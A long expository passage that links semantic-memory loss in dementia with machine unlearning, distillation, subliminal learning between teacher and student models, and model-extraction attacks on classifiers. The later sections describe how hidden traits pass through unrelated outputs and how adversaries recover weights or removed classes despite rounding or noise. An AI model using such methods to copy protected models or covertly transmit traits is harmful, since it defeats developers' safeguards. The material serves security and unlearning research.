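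Alzheimer's disease also damages knowledge of meanings. In *The dynamic time course of semantic memory impairment in Alzheimer's disease* (2002), Giffard, Desgranges and colleagues tested 24 patients four times over 18 months and compared them with 20 healthy people. For pairs from the same category, such as tiger and lion, priming first rose above normal and then fell. For an animal and one of its attributes, such as tiger and stripes, priming was normal at first and declined in the final sessions. The patients' answers to direct questions about the same concepts also suggested that they lost specific attributes first.

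In *When the zebra loses its stripes*, Laisney, Giffard and colleagues used a finer division of word pairs. They tested 16 patients with early Alzheimer's disease, eight with semantic dementia and 30 healthy older people:

| Type of pair | Example | Early Alzheimer's disease | Semantic dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close members of a category | Tiger, lion | Not impaired | Above normal |
| Distant members of a category | Elephant, crocodile | Not impaired | Above normal |
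| Attribute that many members share | Duck, feathers | Not impaired | No priming |
| Distinctive attribute | Zebra, stripes | Impaired | No priming |

The patients with semantic dementia had lost more of their knowledge overall. Laisney and colleagues conclude that both diseases follow the same course, with distinctive attributes lost first and shared ones later. Between these two stages, patients confuse close concepts because little remains to separate them, and this produces the hyperpriming. This order is plausible, but the evidence for it comes partly from comparing two groups with different diseases, and eight patients is a small sample.

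A simpler possible explanation for hyperpriming is that patients respond more slowly to everything. Suppose a healthy person recognises "tiger" in 600 milliseconds after an unrelated word and in 550 after "lion", a difference of 50. A patient who takes twice as long needs 1,200 and 1,100 milliseconds, a difference of 100. The patient shows hyperpriming even though the relation between the two concepts hasn't changed. Cumming, Graham and Patterson (2006), in *Repetition priming and hyperpriming in semantic dementia*, favour this kind of explanation. They tested six patients on words that appeared twice. Patients benefited more from the repetition when they no longer knew the word's meaning, and the size of the benefit was related to how slowly they had responded the first time. Healthy people showed no such relation.

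Slowing alone can't explain all the results in the table, because it would also increase the priming between zebra and stripes, which disappeared. But slowing combined with a loss of distinctive features would produce the same results, even if the concepts of lion and tiger had not become more similar. So the priming studies support the early loss of distinctive features more strongly than they support the merging of neighbouring concepts.

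Attention may also contribute to hyperpriming. *Semantic priming in Alzheimer's dementia* (2001) reports an experiment in which ten patients read words aloud. They showed hyperpriming, but no priming in the conditions that encouraged automatic processing, and they benefited only when a large share of the pairs were related. They may have come to expect related words, in which case their hyperpriming would be weak evidence about how their concepts were arranged.

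### A network that loses its weak links

*Modeling Abnormal Priming in Alzheimer's Patients with a Free Association Network* (Borge-Holthoefer, Moreno and Arenas, 2011) tested whether damage to the links between concepts could cause hyperpriming. Its network of 5,018 words came from a survey in which more than 6,000 people saw cue words and wrote down the first word that came to mind. If 20% of people answer "stripes" to "zebra", the link from zebra to stripes has a strength of 0.2.

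They measured how similar two words are by comparing their outgoing links. If v and w are the lists of link strengths for the two words, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

s = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_N w_N) / (|v| |w|)

Here N is the number of words in the network, and |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 if two words lead to the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they lead to no words in common. A direct link from one word to the other doesn't make them more similar.

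To simulate the disease, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues subtracted a threshold τ from the strength of every link. They deleted links that had been no stronger than τ, then rescaled the rest so that the strengths of each word's outgoing links again added up to 1. Higher values of τ represent later stages of the disease.

For a small invented example, suppose zebra leads to animal (0.5), hooves (0.3) and stripes (0.2), while horse leads to animal (0.5), hooves (0.3) and saddle (0.2). The top of the fraction is 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34. The bottom is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the similarity is 0.89. Raising τ changes it as follows:

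| τ | Link to animal | Link to hooves | Link to stripes or saddle | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | none | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | none | none | none | 0 |

At τ = 0.2, zebra and horse are left with the same links. With further damage they lose those links too, and their similarity drops to zero. Giffard and colleagues observed this rise and fall in patients.

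In the example, the rise comes entirely from the subtraction, which takes a larger share from weak links than from strong ones. Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues attribute the rise to the rescaling, which strengthens the surviving links, but multiplying all of a word's outgoing links by the same number doesn't change the cosine.

Whether zebra and horse merge also depends on which links are weak. Suppose stripes and saddle had the strongest links, at 0.5, followed by animal at 0.3 and hooves at 0.2. The similarity between zebra and horse would then start at 0.34 and fall to 0.24 at τ = 0.1 and 0.10 at τ = 0.2. So in this model, neighbours merge as the network decays if the links they share are stronger than the ones that distinguish them, but otherwise they can become less similar.

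In the full network, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues followed 72 word pairs, 18 of each of four types, based on those Laisney and colleagues used. The similarity of pairs from the same category rose and then fell below its starting level, and the rise was larger for close pairs such as lion and tiger. Pairs like zebra and stripes have few associates in common, so their similarity had vanished by about τ = 0.25. The similarity of pairs with a shared attribute declined more slowly.

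This broadly matches the patients' results, though the lists were too short to give statistically significant results. The researchers also compared the network with priming in healthy people, but they first sorted the values in increasing order. The resulting curves had similar shapes, which doesn't show that the network predicted the right amount of priming for each pair.

### Lost or out of reach

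Deeb and Roger asked whether unlearning methods remove information from a model or only hide it. Researchers have likewise long disagreed about whether semantic dementia destroys what the brain has stored or leaves the knowledge there but prevents patients from getting at it.

Rogers and colleagues compared semantic dementia with semantic aphasia, a difficulty with meaning that follows a stroke in the left half of the brain. Patients with semantic dementia tend to fail on the same concepts from one test to the next, and hints don't help them much. Both findings suggest that they have lost the knowledge. Patients with semantic aphasia are less consistent, and hints help them considerably. They also make mistakes that show they know the right concept, such as calling a squirrel "nuts".

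Patients with semantic dementia and patients with semantic aphasia had a minute to list members of a narrow category, such as birds. Those with semantic dementia couldn't think of many, but only 5% of their answers were wrong, compared with 44% in semantic aphasia. One patient with semantic aphasia listed "parrot, monkey, koala, cat, dog", apparently unable to stop one animal from leading to the next. Rogers and colleagues conclude that patients with semantic aphasia still have most of their stored knowledge but have trouble controlling what comes to mind.

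The evidence on Alzheimer's disease is more mixed. *Knowledge Representations Derived From Semantic Fluency Data* summarises both sides. Patients who can't name an item are also likely to sort it wrongly, which suggests a loss of knowledge. But some patients show normal priming between words even though they struggle to retrieve the concepts deliberately, which suggests that the relations between concepts remain.

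Researchers have used hyperpriming to argue both for a loss of stored knowledge and for impaired access to it. Laisney and colleagues attribute it to lost attributes, while Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues think their model supports impaired access, because damaged links make the network harder to move around. However, the model doesn't seem to favour either explanation. Once the link from zebra to stripes is gone, the network no longer contains the fact that people associate zebras with stripes, which could just as well be called a loss of stored knowledge. Rogers and colleagues point out that the distinction between storage and retrieval comes from conventional computers and blurs in networks, where the same connections both store and retrieve knowledge.

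The practical question in recovering a removed concept is whether any cue brings it back. Consistent failure across many tasks and hints is evidence that the knowledge is gone, but a hint nobody tried might still work. Relearning is another test, for both patients and models.

### What an observer could reconstruct

Suppose an observer has to work out which animal a patient can no longer identify. The observer could guess that the animal is large and has four legs if the patient calls an elephant a "horse", but would learn almost nothing beyond the category if the patient said "animal". The late drawings usually show that the thing is an animal, and sometimes roughly how big it is, but the same drawing might represent a cow, a rhinoceros or a duck.

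Whether this counts as a trace depends on whether the patient was given a picture or a word. A person who had never come across elephants might also call a picture of one "animal" or "horse", just as a classifier that never trained on zebras would probably call one a horse. But someone who had never heard the word "duck" would have no reason to draw an animal when they heard it, so a patient who draws a four-legged duck must still have some knowledge that came from learning about ducks. This suggests that prompting a model with the removed concept's name could reveal more than showing it an example, provided that the model accepts names, which an image classifier with no "zebra" output doesn't.

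Patients may also keep some information that has little to do with similarity. *When the zebra loses its stripes but is still in the savannah* (2014) compared priming from visual attributes with priming from contexts and uses in eight patients with semantic dementia and 31 healthy people. The healthy group showed priming only for visual attributes, and the patients only for contexts and uses. Four of the patients showed the same pattern a year later. Someone who knows that an animal is like a horse and belongs in the savannah is much closer to identifying it as a zebra than someone who knows only that it is like a horse.

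The category itself may not always survive so well. Simoes Loureiro and Lefebvre (2016) found that in Alzheimer's disease, links between members of the same category deteriorated early, and that concepts of natural things, such as animals, were more vulnerable than concepts of manufactured things.

None of this shows that losing a concept leaves a trace in its intact neighbours. In hyperpriming, the relation between lion and tiger seems to change as patients lose knowledge of lions and tigers themselves. Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues cite findings that hyperpriming was most noticeable for items that patients had partly lost, while items they still knew showed normal priming. If two intact concepts keep their normal relation while others around them fade, an observer can't use that relation to work out what has been lost. But the priming studies weren't designed to detect small changes in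 the relations between intact concepts, so they may have missed them.

### How unlearning differs from the disease

Semantic dementia damages cells and connections that many concepts share, so a patient's concept of an elephant fades along with those of rhinoceroses, camels and eventually horses. In contrast, a developer who deliberately removes zebras from a classifier usually continues to train it on horses and donkeys, or at least checks that it can still recognise them. This preserves the similar concepts, but it could also repair some of the changes that would have revealed the zebra concept's former position.

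The order of loss also differs. In patients, familiar and typical concepts outlast rare and unusual ones, and broad categories outlast details. A developer can remove the most familiar and typical animal in the dataset and leave a rare one untouched. Some methods also push the model away from the removed answer, as when the zebra row of the last layer ends up pointing away from the average zebra feature vector. Nothing in semantic dementia seems to work like that. A classifier that had unlearned elephants might well avoid "horse" and give a more distant answer, which can be checked directly in how unlearned classifiers rank the remaining classes.

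Semantic dementia progresses gradually, so researchers can watch a patient's word for an elephant change from "elephant" to "horse" and then to "animal". Unlearning may take only a few training steps, and an adversary normally sees the model only afterward, like a doctor who first meets a patient at a late stage and has no earlier drawings for comparison.

A patient has no retrained reference either. Healthy people of the same age show what the patient would probably know without the disease, but not how the patient would arrange animals if they had never learned about elephants. The priming studies therefore compare damaged knowledge with intact knowledge, and can't show how either differs from knowledge that never included the concept. Patients also live with their damaged concepts for years and may come to rely more on whatever still works, such as the link between zebras and the savannah.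 An unlearned model doesn't adapt this way unless someone trains it further.

Gradually adding random noise to all of a classifier's weights would resemble semantic dementia more closely than most unlearning does. If Rogers and colleagues' explanation is right, the classifier should start to confuse zebras with horses well before it confuses zebras with trucks.

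## What soft labels reveal about classes that were left out

A classifier's soft labels give a probability to every wrong answer at once, whereas a patient who calls an elephant a "horse" gives only one. The soft labels for horses and donkeys therefore include a small probability of "zebra", which can be enough to teach another model to recognise zebras without any photographs of them.

### Training on another model's probabilities

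Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large one. They run the teacher on a collection of inputs (the transfer set), record the probabilities it gives each class (its soft labels), and train the student to match them. The transfer set can leave out some of the teacher's training data, and its inputs don't need correct labels.

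*Dark knowledge*, a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, says that a correct label gives the student at most log N bits of information for a choice among N answers, or 3.3 bits for ten digits. A soft label can give much more. When Hinton and his colleagues trained a speech recogniser on 3% of its usual data, it correctly classified at most 44.5% of the short stretches of sound. Adding soft labels from an existing model raised this to 57.0%, close to that model's own 58.9%.

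Much of this extra information is in very small probabilities. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. For another 2 it may be the other way round. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but at the normal temperature of 1 they are too close to zero to affect the student's training.

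A higher temperature solves this problem. In the softmax formula, the ratio of two probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), so going from temperature 1 to temperature T replaces the ratio by its T-th root. The 3 is 1,000 times as likely as the 7 at temperature 1. At temperature 20 it is only about 1.4 times as likely, because 1.4 is roughly the 20th root of 1,000. If the other seven digits also have one chance in a billion each, the soft label changes like this:

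| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost 100% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 11.5% |
| 7 | 0.0000001% | 8.2% |
| Each other digit | 0.0000001% | 8.2% |

The gradient that corrects the student's logit for answer i is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, where pᵢ is the teacher's probability, qᵢ is the student's, and T is the temperature. If the student wrongly gives the 3 the probability that belongs to the 7, the correction is about 0.000001 at temperature 1 and about 0.0017 at temperature 20. After training, the student's temperature is set back to 1.

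Raising the temperature further doesn't always help. At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly. These include very negative logits, which the teacher's training hardly constrained and which may be mostly noise. Hinton and colleagues found that a student with 30 units in each hidden layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well.

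### A student that never saw a 3

Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their teacher network had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each and made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when also trained on the teacher's soft labels at temperature 20.

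Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3, so it recognised 87% of the 3s. Most of its errors occurred because the bias for 3, a constant that the last layer adds to the score for 3, was too low. Training had lowered it too far because the transfer set contained no 3s. When they raised the bias by 3.5, the student made 109 errors, 14 of them on 3s. It then recognised 98.6% of the 3s without having trained on any, although its errors on the other nine digits rose from 73 to 95.

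They raised the bias by 3.5 because that gave the best results on the test set, which contains labelled 3s. An adversary without labelled 3s would have to find the value another way, perhaps by raising the bias until about a tenth of unlabelled digits were classified as 3s.

In a more extreme run, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s. The student misclassified 47.3% of the test images, but its error fell to 13.2% after Hinton and colleagues lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6. A student that could recognize only those two digits would have misclassified about 80%, so the soft labels for 7s and 8s must have contained a good deal of information about the other eight digits.

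Some 8s have a gap on the left and look rather like a 3, and some 2s have the rounded top of a 3. The teacher gives such images a higher score for 3, and the student learns which features raise that score. A real 3 has many of these features together. Similarly, a student might learn about stripes from photographs of horses standing in the shadow of a fence, if the teacher gave those photographs a slightly higher score for zebra.

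The 3s were missing only from the student's images. The teacher had trained on thousands of them, and every soft label included its score for 3. The student therefore had information about how 3 resembles the other digits, which deleting 3's row from a similarity table would have removed. A developer who removes zebras from a classifier would normally remove the zebra score too, so a student trained on that classifier's soft labels would not get the equivalent information about zebras.

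A stricter experiment would hide the teacher's score for 3 and rescale the other nine. This would preserve the ratios between those nine, which the teacher's experience with 3s might have influenced slightly. The student's output for 3 would get no training, so the experimenter would have to give the student a few labelled 3s afterwards. If it learned them faster than a student whose teacher had never seen a 3, the nine scores would contain some information about 3s. Hinton and colleagues don't report such a run. The closest published test seems to be one on random data, where the classes don't resemble each other.

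### Labels without a pattern

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, gave random points random labels, so nothing about a point predicted its label. A large enough network can still memorise the labels. They trained a teacher until it labelled every point correctly, then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%.

With three classes, students trained on the labels alone classified about 30% of the held-out points correctly, which is roughly chance. Students trained on soft labels classified about 50% correctly. With 20 classes, the figures were about 6% and 66%. No general rule determined the held-out labels, so the information must have come from the teacher's memory of those points, through its soft labels for other points.

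A linear classifier shows how a student can work out a teacher's answer for a point outside the transfer set. Suppose the teacher computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for each point and answers A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. It gives the point (1, 0) an 88% probability of A, and the point (1, 1) a 27% probability. The formula ln(p/(1 − p)) turns these probabilities back into scores of about 2 and −1. So w₁ = 2 and w₁ + w₂ = −1, which makes w₂ = −3. The student can now calculate that the teacher gives the point (2, 1), which wasn't in the transfer set, a score of 1 and the answer A.

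If the student had only the answers, A for the first point and B for the second, the only constraints would be that w₁ is positive and w₁ + w₂ is negative. Weights of 2 and −3 meet both constraints, but so do weights of 1 and −3, which would give (2, 1) the answer B instead of A.

A linear teacher with d weights takes d independent equations of this kind. If it memorised n points and the student sees a fraction ρ of them, the student has ρn equations and can solve for the weights once ρn reaches d, or

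n/d ≥ 1/ρ

Behrens and Zdeborová call this the identifiability threshold. There is also an upper limit on n, because a linear teacher can memorise random labels for only about 2d points. In their experiments with 1,600 weights and ρ = 0.8, students recovered at least 99% of the held-out labels once n/d reached about 1.26. At that point the teacher had memorised roughly 2,000 labels, and the student inferred the 400 or so it hadn't seen. If the student sees less than half the points, the threshold is above 2, so the teacher can no longer memorise all the labels by the time the student has enough data to identify the teacher's weights. Below the threshold, students can still do better than chance, because even a few equations rule out many possible weights.

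Adding classes gives the teacher more weights, but each soft label also provides more scores, so the student needs about the same number of points.

Networks with a hidden layer behaved less smoothly. Some students memorised the soft labels and did only moderately well on the held-out points. With more data, others switched during training from memorising soft labels to matching the teacher's function, and their accuracy jumped to 100%.

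Temperature affects which of these a student learns. Near zero, a soft label becomes an ordinary label, and at extremely high temperatures all the probabilities become equal, so both extremes destroy the extra information. In between, a higher temperature pushes the student towards copying the teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová also used a task that does have a rule, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. They stopped training some teachers once they had memorised their examples but not yet found the rule. At temperature 10, students of these teachers recovered held-out examples that the teacher had memorised, but did badly on new ones. At temperature 0.1, the teacher made no difference, and with enough examples students could find the rule that their teacher had not found.

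The effect also occurred in GPT-2, an early language model. A teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Students trained with soft labels on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the remaining ones, respectively. Guessing would get 0.1% right.

Behrens and Zdeborová then removed a class in two ways, using a network with 100 classes. When they took out every example of one class but left its scores in the soft labels of the other classes, students still did well on held-out examples of that class, much as Hinton's student did on 3s. When they kept the examples but set the class's probability to zero in the other classes' soft labels, accuracy on that class fell sharply, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. Most of what students could learn about the class came from its scores on examples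 of other classes.

This suggests that hiding a class's score makes a big difference, but setting the score to zero isn't quite the same as hiding it. A student trained on a zero learns that the class is practically impossible for that input, which may suppress the class more than leaving its score out of training would. And because the points were random, the test can't show whether the relations among horses, donkeys and tigers contain any information about zebras.

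### Learning digits from meaningless outputs

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues devised an experiment in which a student network never sees the teacher's scores for any class. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Each network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three spare ones that stand for nothing. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits using only the first ten, but this training also changes the spare outputs because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts with the same random weights the teacher had before training and learns to match only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of random noise.

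Kitkana and Arora's students classified 55.3% of the test digits correctly on average, with individual runs between 26% and 76%, even though they were trained without any digits, correct labels or teacher's scores for digits. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, where a student picks up an ability or preference from data that seems unrelated to it.

A network with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that learning digits changed the teacher's weights by 3 and −1. For one noise image, a spare output rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first weight and by 2 for each unit increase in the second, so the teacher's training changed this output by 3 − 2 = 1. To match that change, the student adjusts its weights in proportion to (1, 2), which moves the first weight in the same direction as the teacher's and the second in the opposite direction.

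For another noise image, raising the first weight by 1 raises the output by 1, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 1. The teacher's weights changed by (3, −1), so its output on this image rose by 3 + 1 = 4, and the student's step is proportional to 4 × (1, −1), or (4, −4). The two steps add up to (5, −2), which is almost exactly the same direction as the teacher's change. By matching a meaningless output, the student has started to repeat what the teacher learned from digits.

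In general, let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights and J the matrix of how strongly each spare output depends on each weight. If the changes are small, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and the student can't start by moving away from the teacher. If the student starts from different random weights, the difference between the two models' outputs mostly reflects their unrelated starting points, so reducing it may not teach the student anything about digits.

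The argument covers only one small step, and real training takes many, so Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient throughout training with the gradient that would improve its digit recognition. The two pointed in somewhat similar directions in 78% of steps, but the average cosine between them was only 0.0075, where 1 would be perfect agreement. To test whether such weak agreement mattered, they removed the shared component whenever it was positive. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, about chance, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. A milder intervention, holding the student's spare outputs close to their original values early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49.0%.

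*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation using kernels, which measure how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. In a simplified case where teacher and student each take one step, the change in the student's digit scores is proportional to MMᵀ times the change that would reduce the teacher's error, where the matrix M describes how training the spare outputs on noise affects the digit scores. Multiplying by MMᵀ can shrink or tilt the direction of that change but never reverse it. Other terms appear over many steps, but Li and colleagues argue that these largely cancel out while the helpful term accumulates.

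Their experiments support the main part of this account:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Same starting weights, only the spare outputs' last-layer weights trained | 8.4% |
| Same starting weights, only the earlier layers trained | 73.1% |

The knowledge passes through the layers that digits and spare outputs share. Accuracy rose steeply as the number of spare outputs increased from one to about five or ten and then levelled off, because the rank of MMᵀ, the number of independent directions it can transmit, can't exceed the number of spare outputs. Random noise worked better than real digits, which Li and colleagues attribute to the wider range of hidden features that noise activates.

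The effect may not require identical starting weights. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found on MNIST that teacher and student don't need closely matched starting weights as long as their output layers are compatible. This needn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose differently initialised students presumably also had different output layers.

### Preferences and skills in language models

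In language models, the usual experiment gives a teacher model a preference, such as a liking for cats, and has it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists then names cats as its favourite animal far more often. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this would be less surprising if the student saw the teacher's full probabilities, but that it also happens when the student sees only the numbers.

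*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of this to a single steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. The direction that makes a model favour cats also affects which numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate these side effects acquires the direction and therefore the preference. Because the side effects differ from model to model, Blank and colleagues expect the preference not to pass between different models.

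Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a teacher's preference can pass between small language models with different starting weights, training data and even architectures, though usually much more weakly when the student sees only sampled numbers rather than full probabilities. Among Pythia students whose preference exceeded that of every control, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data. With full probabilities, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

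A teacher model can also pass more complicated abilities to a student through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary function that no model could have seen before. The student trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers filtered out digits and words related to the task, and masked them in the teacher's probabilities. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula.

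A steering vector optimised for the task did as well as the student on inputs similar to those in training, but outside the training range it explained only 11% of the variance, compared with the student's 29%. So a single vector probably doesn't fully explain skills of this kind.

### Copying a class or copying the weights

These experiments involve two different leaks. Hinton's student model learned about 3s from their resemblance to other digits. It was smaller than its teacher, but that didn't matter much because any good classifier can learn the resemblance from the images. But the student needed the teacher's score for 3 and could learn only what that score reflected, so it couldn't have picked up an unrelated fact about the teacher's 3s, like the photographer's coin toss in the zebra example.

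With random labels and spare outputs, the student had no similarities between classes to use. The soft labels narrowed down what the teacher's weights could be, and the student then reproduced what those weights did for other inputs and outputs. This can transmit arbitrary facts even when none of the outputs contain them. However, the student needs either enough precise outputs to work out the teacher's function or a network already similar to the teacher's.

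Tang and colleagues ran a test that partly separates the two. A student learned from a teacher's ten most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) at each position, and picked up the teacher's preference for bears. The researchers then removed 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison. The preference still passed on, but much more weakly, when teacher and student came from the same model. Almost none of it passed on when the student was a different, larger model. This is roughly what one would expect if the animal names carried most of the information between different models, while similar weights provided a further route within the same model. However, words related to bears may have remained in the comparison, and the weak transfer of preferences through numbers between different models doesn't fit this explanation neatly.

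If a developer removes zebras and drops the zebra score, nobody can learn about zebras from that score. The other leak could remain if knowledge of zebras survives elsewhere in the weights, as Jeon and colleagues found for several unlearning methods. A student that closely copied the earlier layers would also copy this knowledge, and might then need only a few labelled zebras to use it. An adversary could have the starting weights needed for this if the developer built the classifier from a public model. But copying the weights reveals no trace if they match the retrained reference.

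The teachers in all these experiments still had the knowledge that their students acquired. The results therefore show what soft labels can transmit, but not how much of the removed knowledge an unlearned model could still pass on. Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one can even make the removal more thorough.

### Hiding and rounding the probabilities

A developer who offers a model over the internet can decide how much of its output users see. The obvious step for a removed class is to leave out its score, which users don't need. The developer could also return only the top answer, round the probabilities, add noise, or list only the most likely answers. Each of these further steps gives honest users less information about the model's confidence, which they may want.

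Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how much such restrictions slow down a learner that is trying to match a teacher's probabilities. In their setting there are S possible inputs and A possible answers, and the learner sees n examples. The last column gives the rough number of examples needed for an average error of 0.1 with 100 inputs and ten answers, ignoring constant factors:

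| What the learner sees | Error in the worst case | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | √(SA/n) | 100,000 |
| An answer and its probability | SA/n | 10,000 |
| All the probabilities | S/n | 1,000 |

Learning is still possible here when the probabilities are hidden, but it is a hundred times less efficient. Each answer is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the frequencies of many answers approximate the soft label. Tang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced a teacher's number sequences with random ones that kept only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family.

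An image classifier that always returns its top answer reveals less. It labels a clear 2 as "2" every time the adversary queries it, so the adversary has to learn from images near the boundary between two classes. The mathematics also treats each input separately, so it can't show how well a learner would do on a class left out of its training data.

How much a student learns without the teacher's probabilities varies. When Dubiński and colleagues' student saw only the teacher's words, it learned the format of the answers but nothing else useful about the random network. But another student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained only on the words of a better counter's answers to unrelated instructions. This student could already count letters to some extent, so it may have needed less information than one learning a completely new function.

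Without rounding, an adversary could take the 20th root of each probability and rescale the results to get the soft label at temperature 20, even if the developer never offers that setting. Rounding to four decimal places limits this by turning any probability below 0.00005 into zero, so a probability stays above zero only when its logit is within about 9.9 of the highest one. Rounding would erase both small probabilities in the handwritten 2 example but none in the zebra example, and an adversary could look for ambiguous images on which more probabilities stay above zero.

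Rounding also looks more effective against a fixed attack than against one that adapts. An attacker can estimate how quickly an output changes by altering the input by a small amount h and dividing the change in the output by h. Rounding to four decimals can distort that change by up to 0.0001, so the error in the rate is up to 0.01 for h = 0.01 but only about 0.0003 for h = 0.3. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports an attack on part of a language model in which increasing h raised a score for recovering the direction of the weights from 0.33 to 0.92, despite the rounding. The attack assumes direct access to the outputs of an internal component, which an ordinary service wouldn't give. For small networks, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier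 work that limited precision doesn't generally prevent an outsider from recovering the weights, even if the outsider sees only the predicted class.

Noise has a more predictable effect. *Caliber* (2026) proposes adding random errors to the confidence scores a service returns, in an amount adjusted to each model. If the errors are independent and average zero, an adversary can average them out by repeating a query, but reducing them to a tenth takes about a hundred repetitions. This makes large-scale copying more expensive, but someone who needs soft labels for only a few hundred images might pay for the extra queries.

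Listing only the top few answers can also fail. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, deleting even the smallest of 100 probabilities seriously reduced the recovery of memorised labels when the student would otherwise have matched its teacher. But in Tang and colleagues' experiments with language models, comparing only five to 30 likely tokens increased the transfer of a preference. The list changes at every position, so over a long text it can cover many different tokens.

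None of these measures protects a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run it and read the logits directly.

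## How classifiers rank the neighbours of an unlearned class

When an unlearned classifier is given a photograph from the removed class, its scores for the remaining classes may differ from those of a reference model retrained without that class. The CIFAR-10 reference that mostly labels cars as trucks is typical. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues left out each of the ten classes in turn, each reference assigned most photographs of the missing class to a few similar classes. Cars and trucks formed separate clusters in the original model's representations but merged in the reference's. In CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, beavers merged with shrews.

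An unlearned model can give much the same answers as one retrained without the removed class. In *Deep Unlearning*, Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) removed cats from a CIFAR-10 classifier by finding the directions in each layer that the model uses for cats but not for the other classes, and deleting them from the weights. The model then labelled many cats as other animals, most often dogs, and a model retrained without cats showed a similar pattern. Someone who compared only the top answers might conclude that the removal left no trace.

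### How many cars pass as trucks

The scores behind the top answers can still differ. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe their test for this as a game. One player trains a classifier on all ten classes and makes it unlearn cars, then trains a second classifier without cars. A coin toss decides which of the two the attacker receives. The attacker knows that the class in question is cars, and has to say whether the classifier ever trained on them. The attacker's steps are:

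1. Train a few references on the other nine classes. (The main experiments used three.)
2. Record a reference's truck logit for test photographs of all nine classes, and find the rule that best separates trucks from the rest using this one number. Such a rule will usually amount to a cut-off.
3. Apply the rule to test photographs of cars, and count how many pass as trucks.
4. Do the same for ships, birds and the other remaining classes. The nearest neighbour is the class that the most cars pass as, which here is trucks.
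5. Fit a new cut-off to the truck logits of the classifier under test, and count how many cars pass.

Suppose that in one reference most trucks have a truck logit above 5 and most other things don't. If 901 of the 1,000 test photographs of cars score above 5, the result is 90.1%. The percentage therefore measures how truck-like cars look to the classifier. It isn't the attacker's success rate, and neither a high nor a low value is good in itself. What matters is the gap between the classifier and the references:

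| Method | Cars that pass as trucks | 8s that pass as 3s | Beavers that pass as shrews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 90.1% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the retained classes | 76.7% | 58.7% | 56.8% |
| Deleting directions (Kodge and colleagues) | 52.2% | 49.6% | 39.2% |
| Random labels | 35.2% | 46.1% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 17.1% | 19.3% | 14.4% |
| SCRUB | 9.7% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
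| SalUn | 6.5% | 7.4% | 6.5% |

The columns are for CIFAR-10, MNIST and CIFAR-100, in that order. The references had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point for cars, so even the fine-tuned model, 13 points lower, stands out. The researchers describe their test as heuristic, and they report these gaps rather than how often an attacker would win the game.

### Too little similarity

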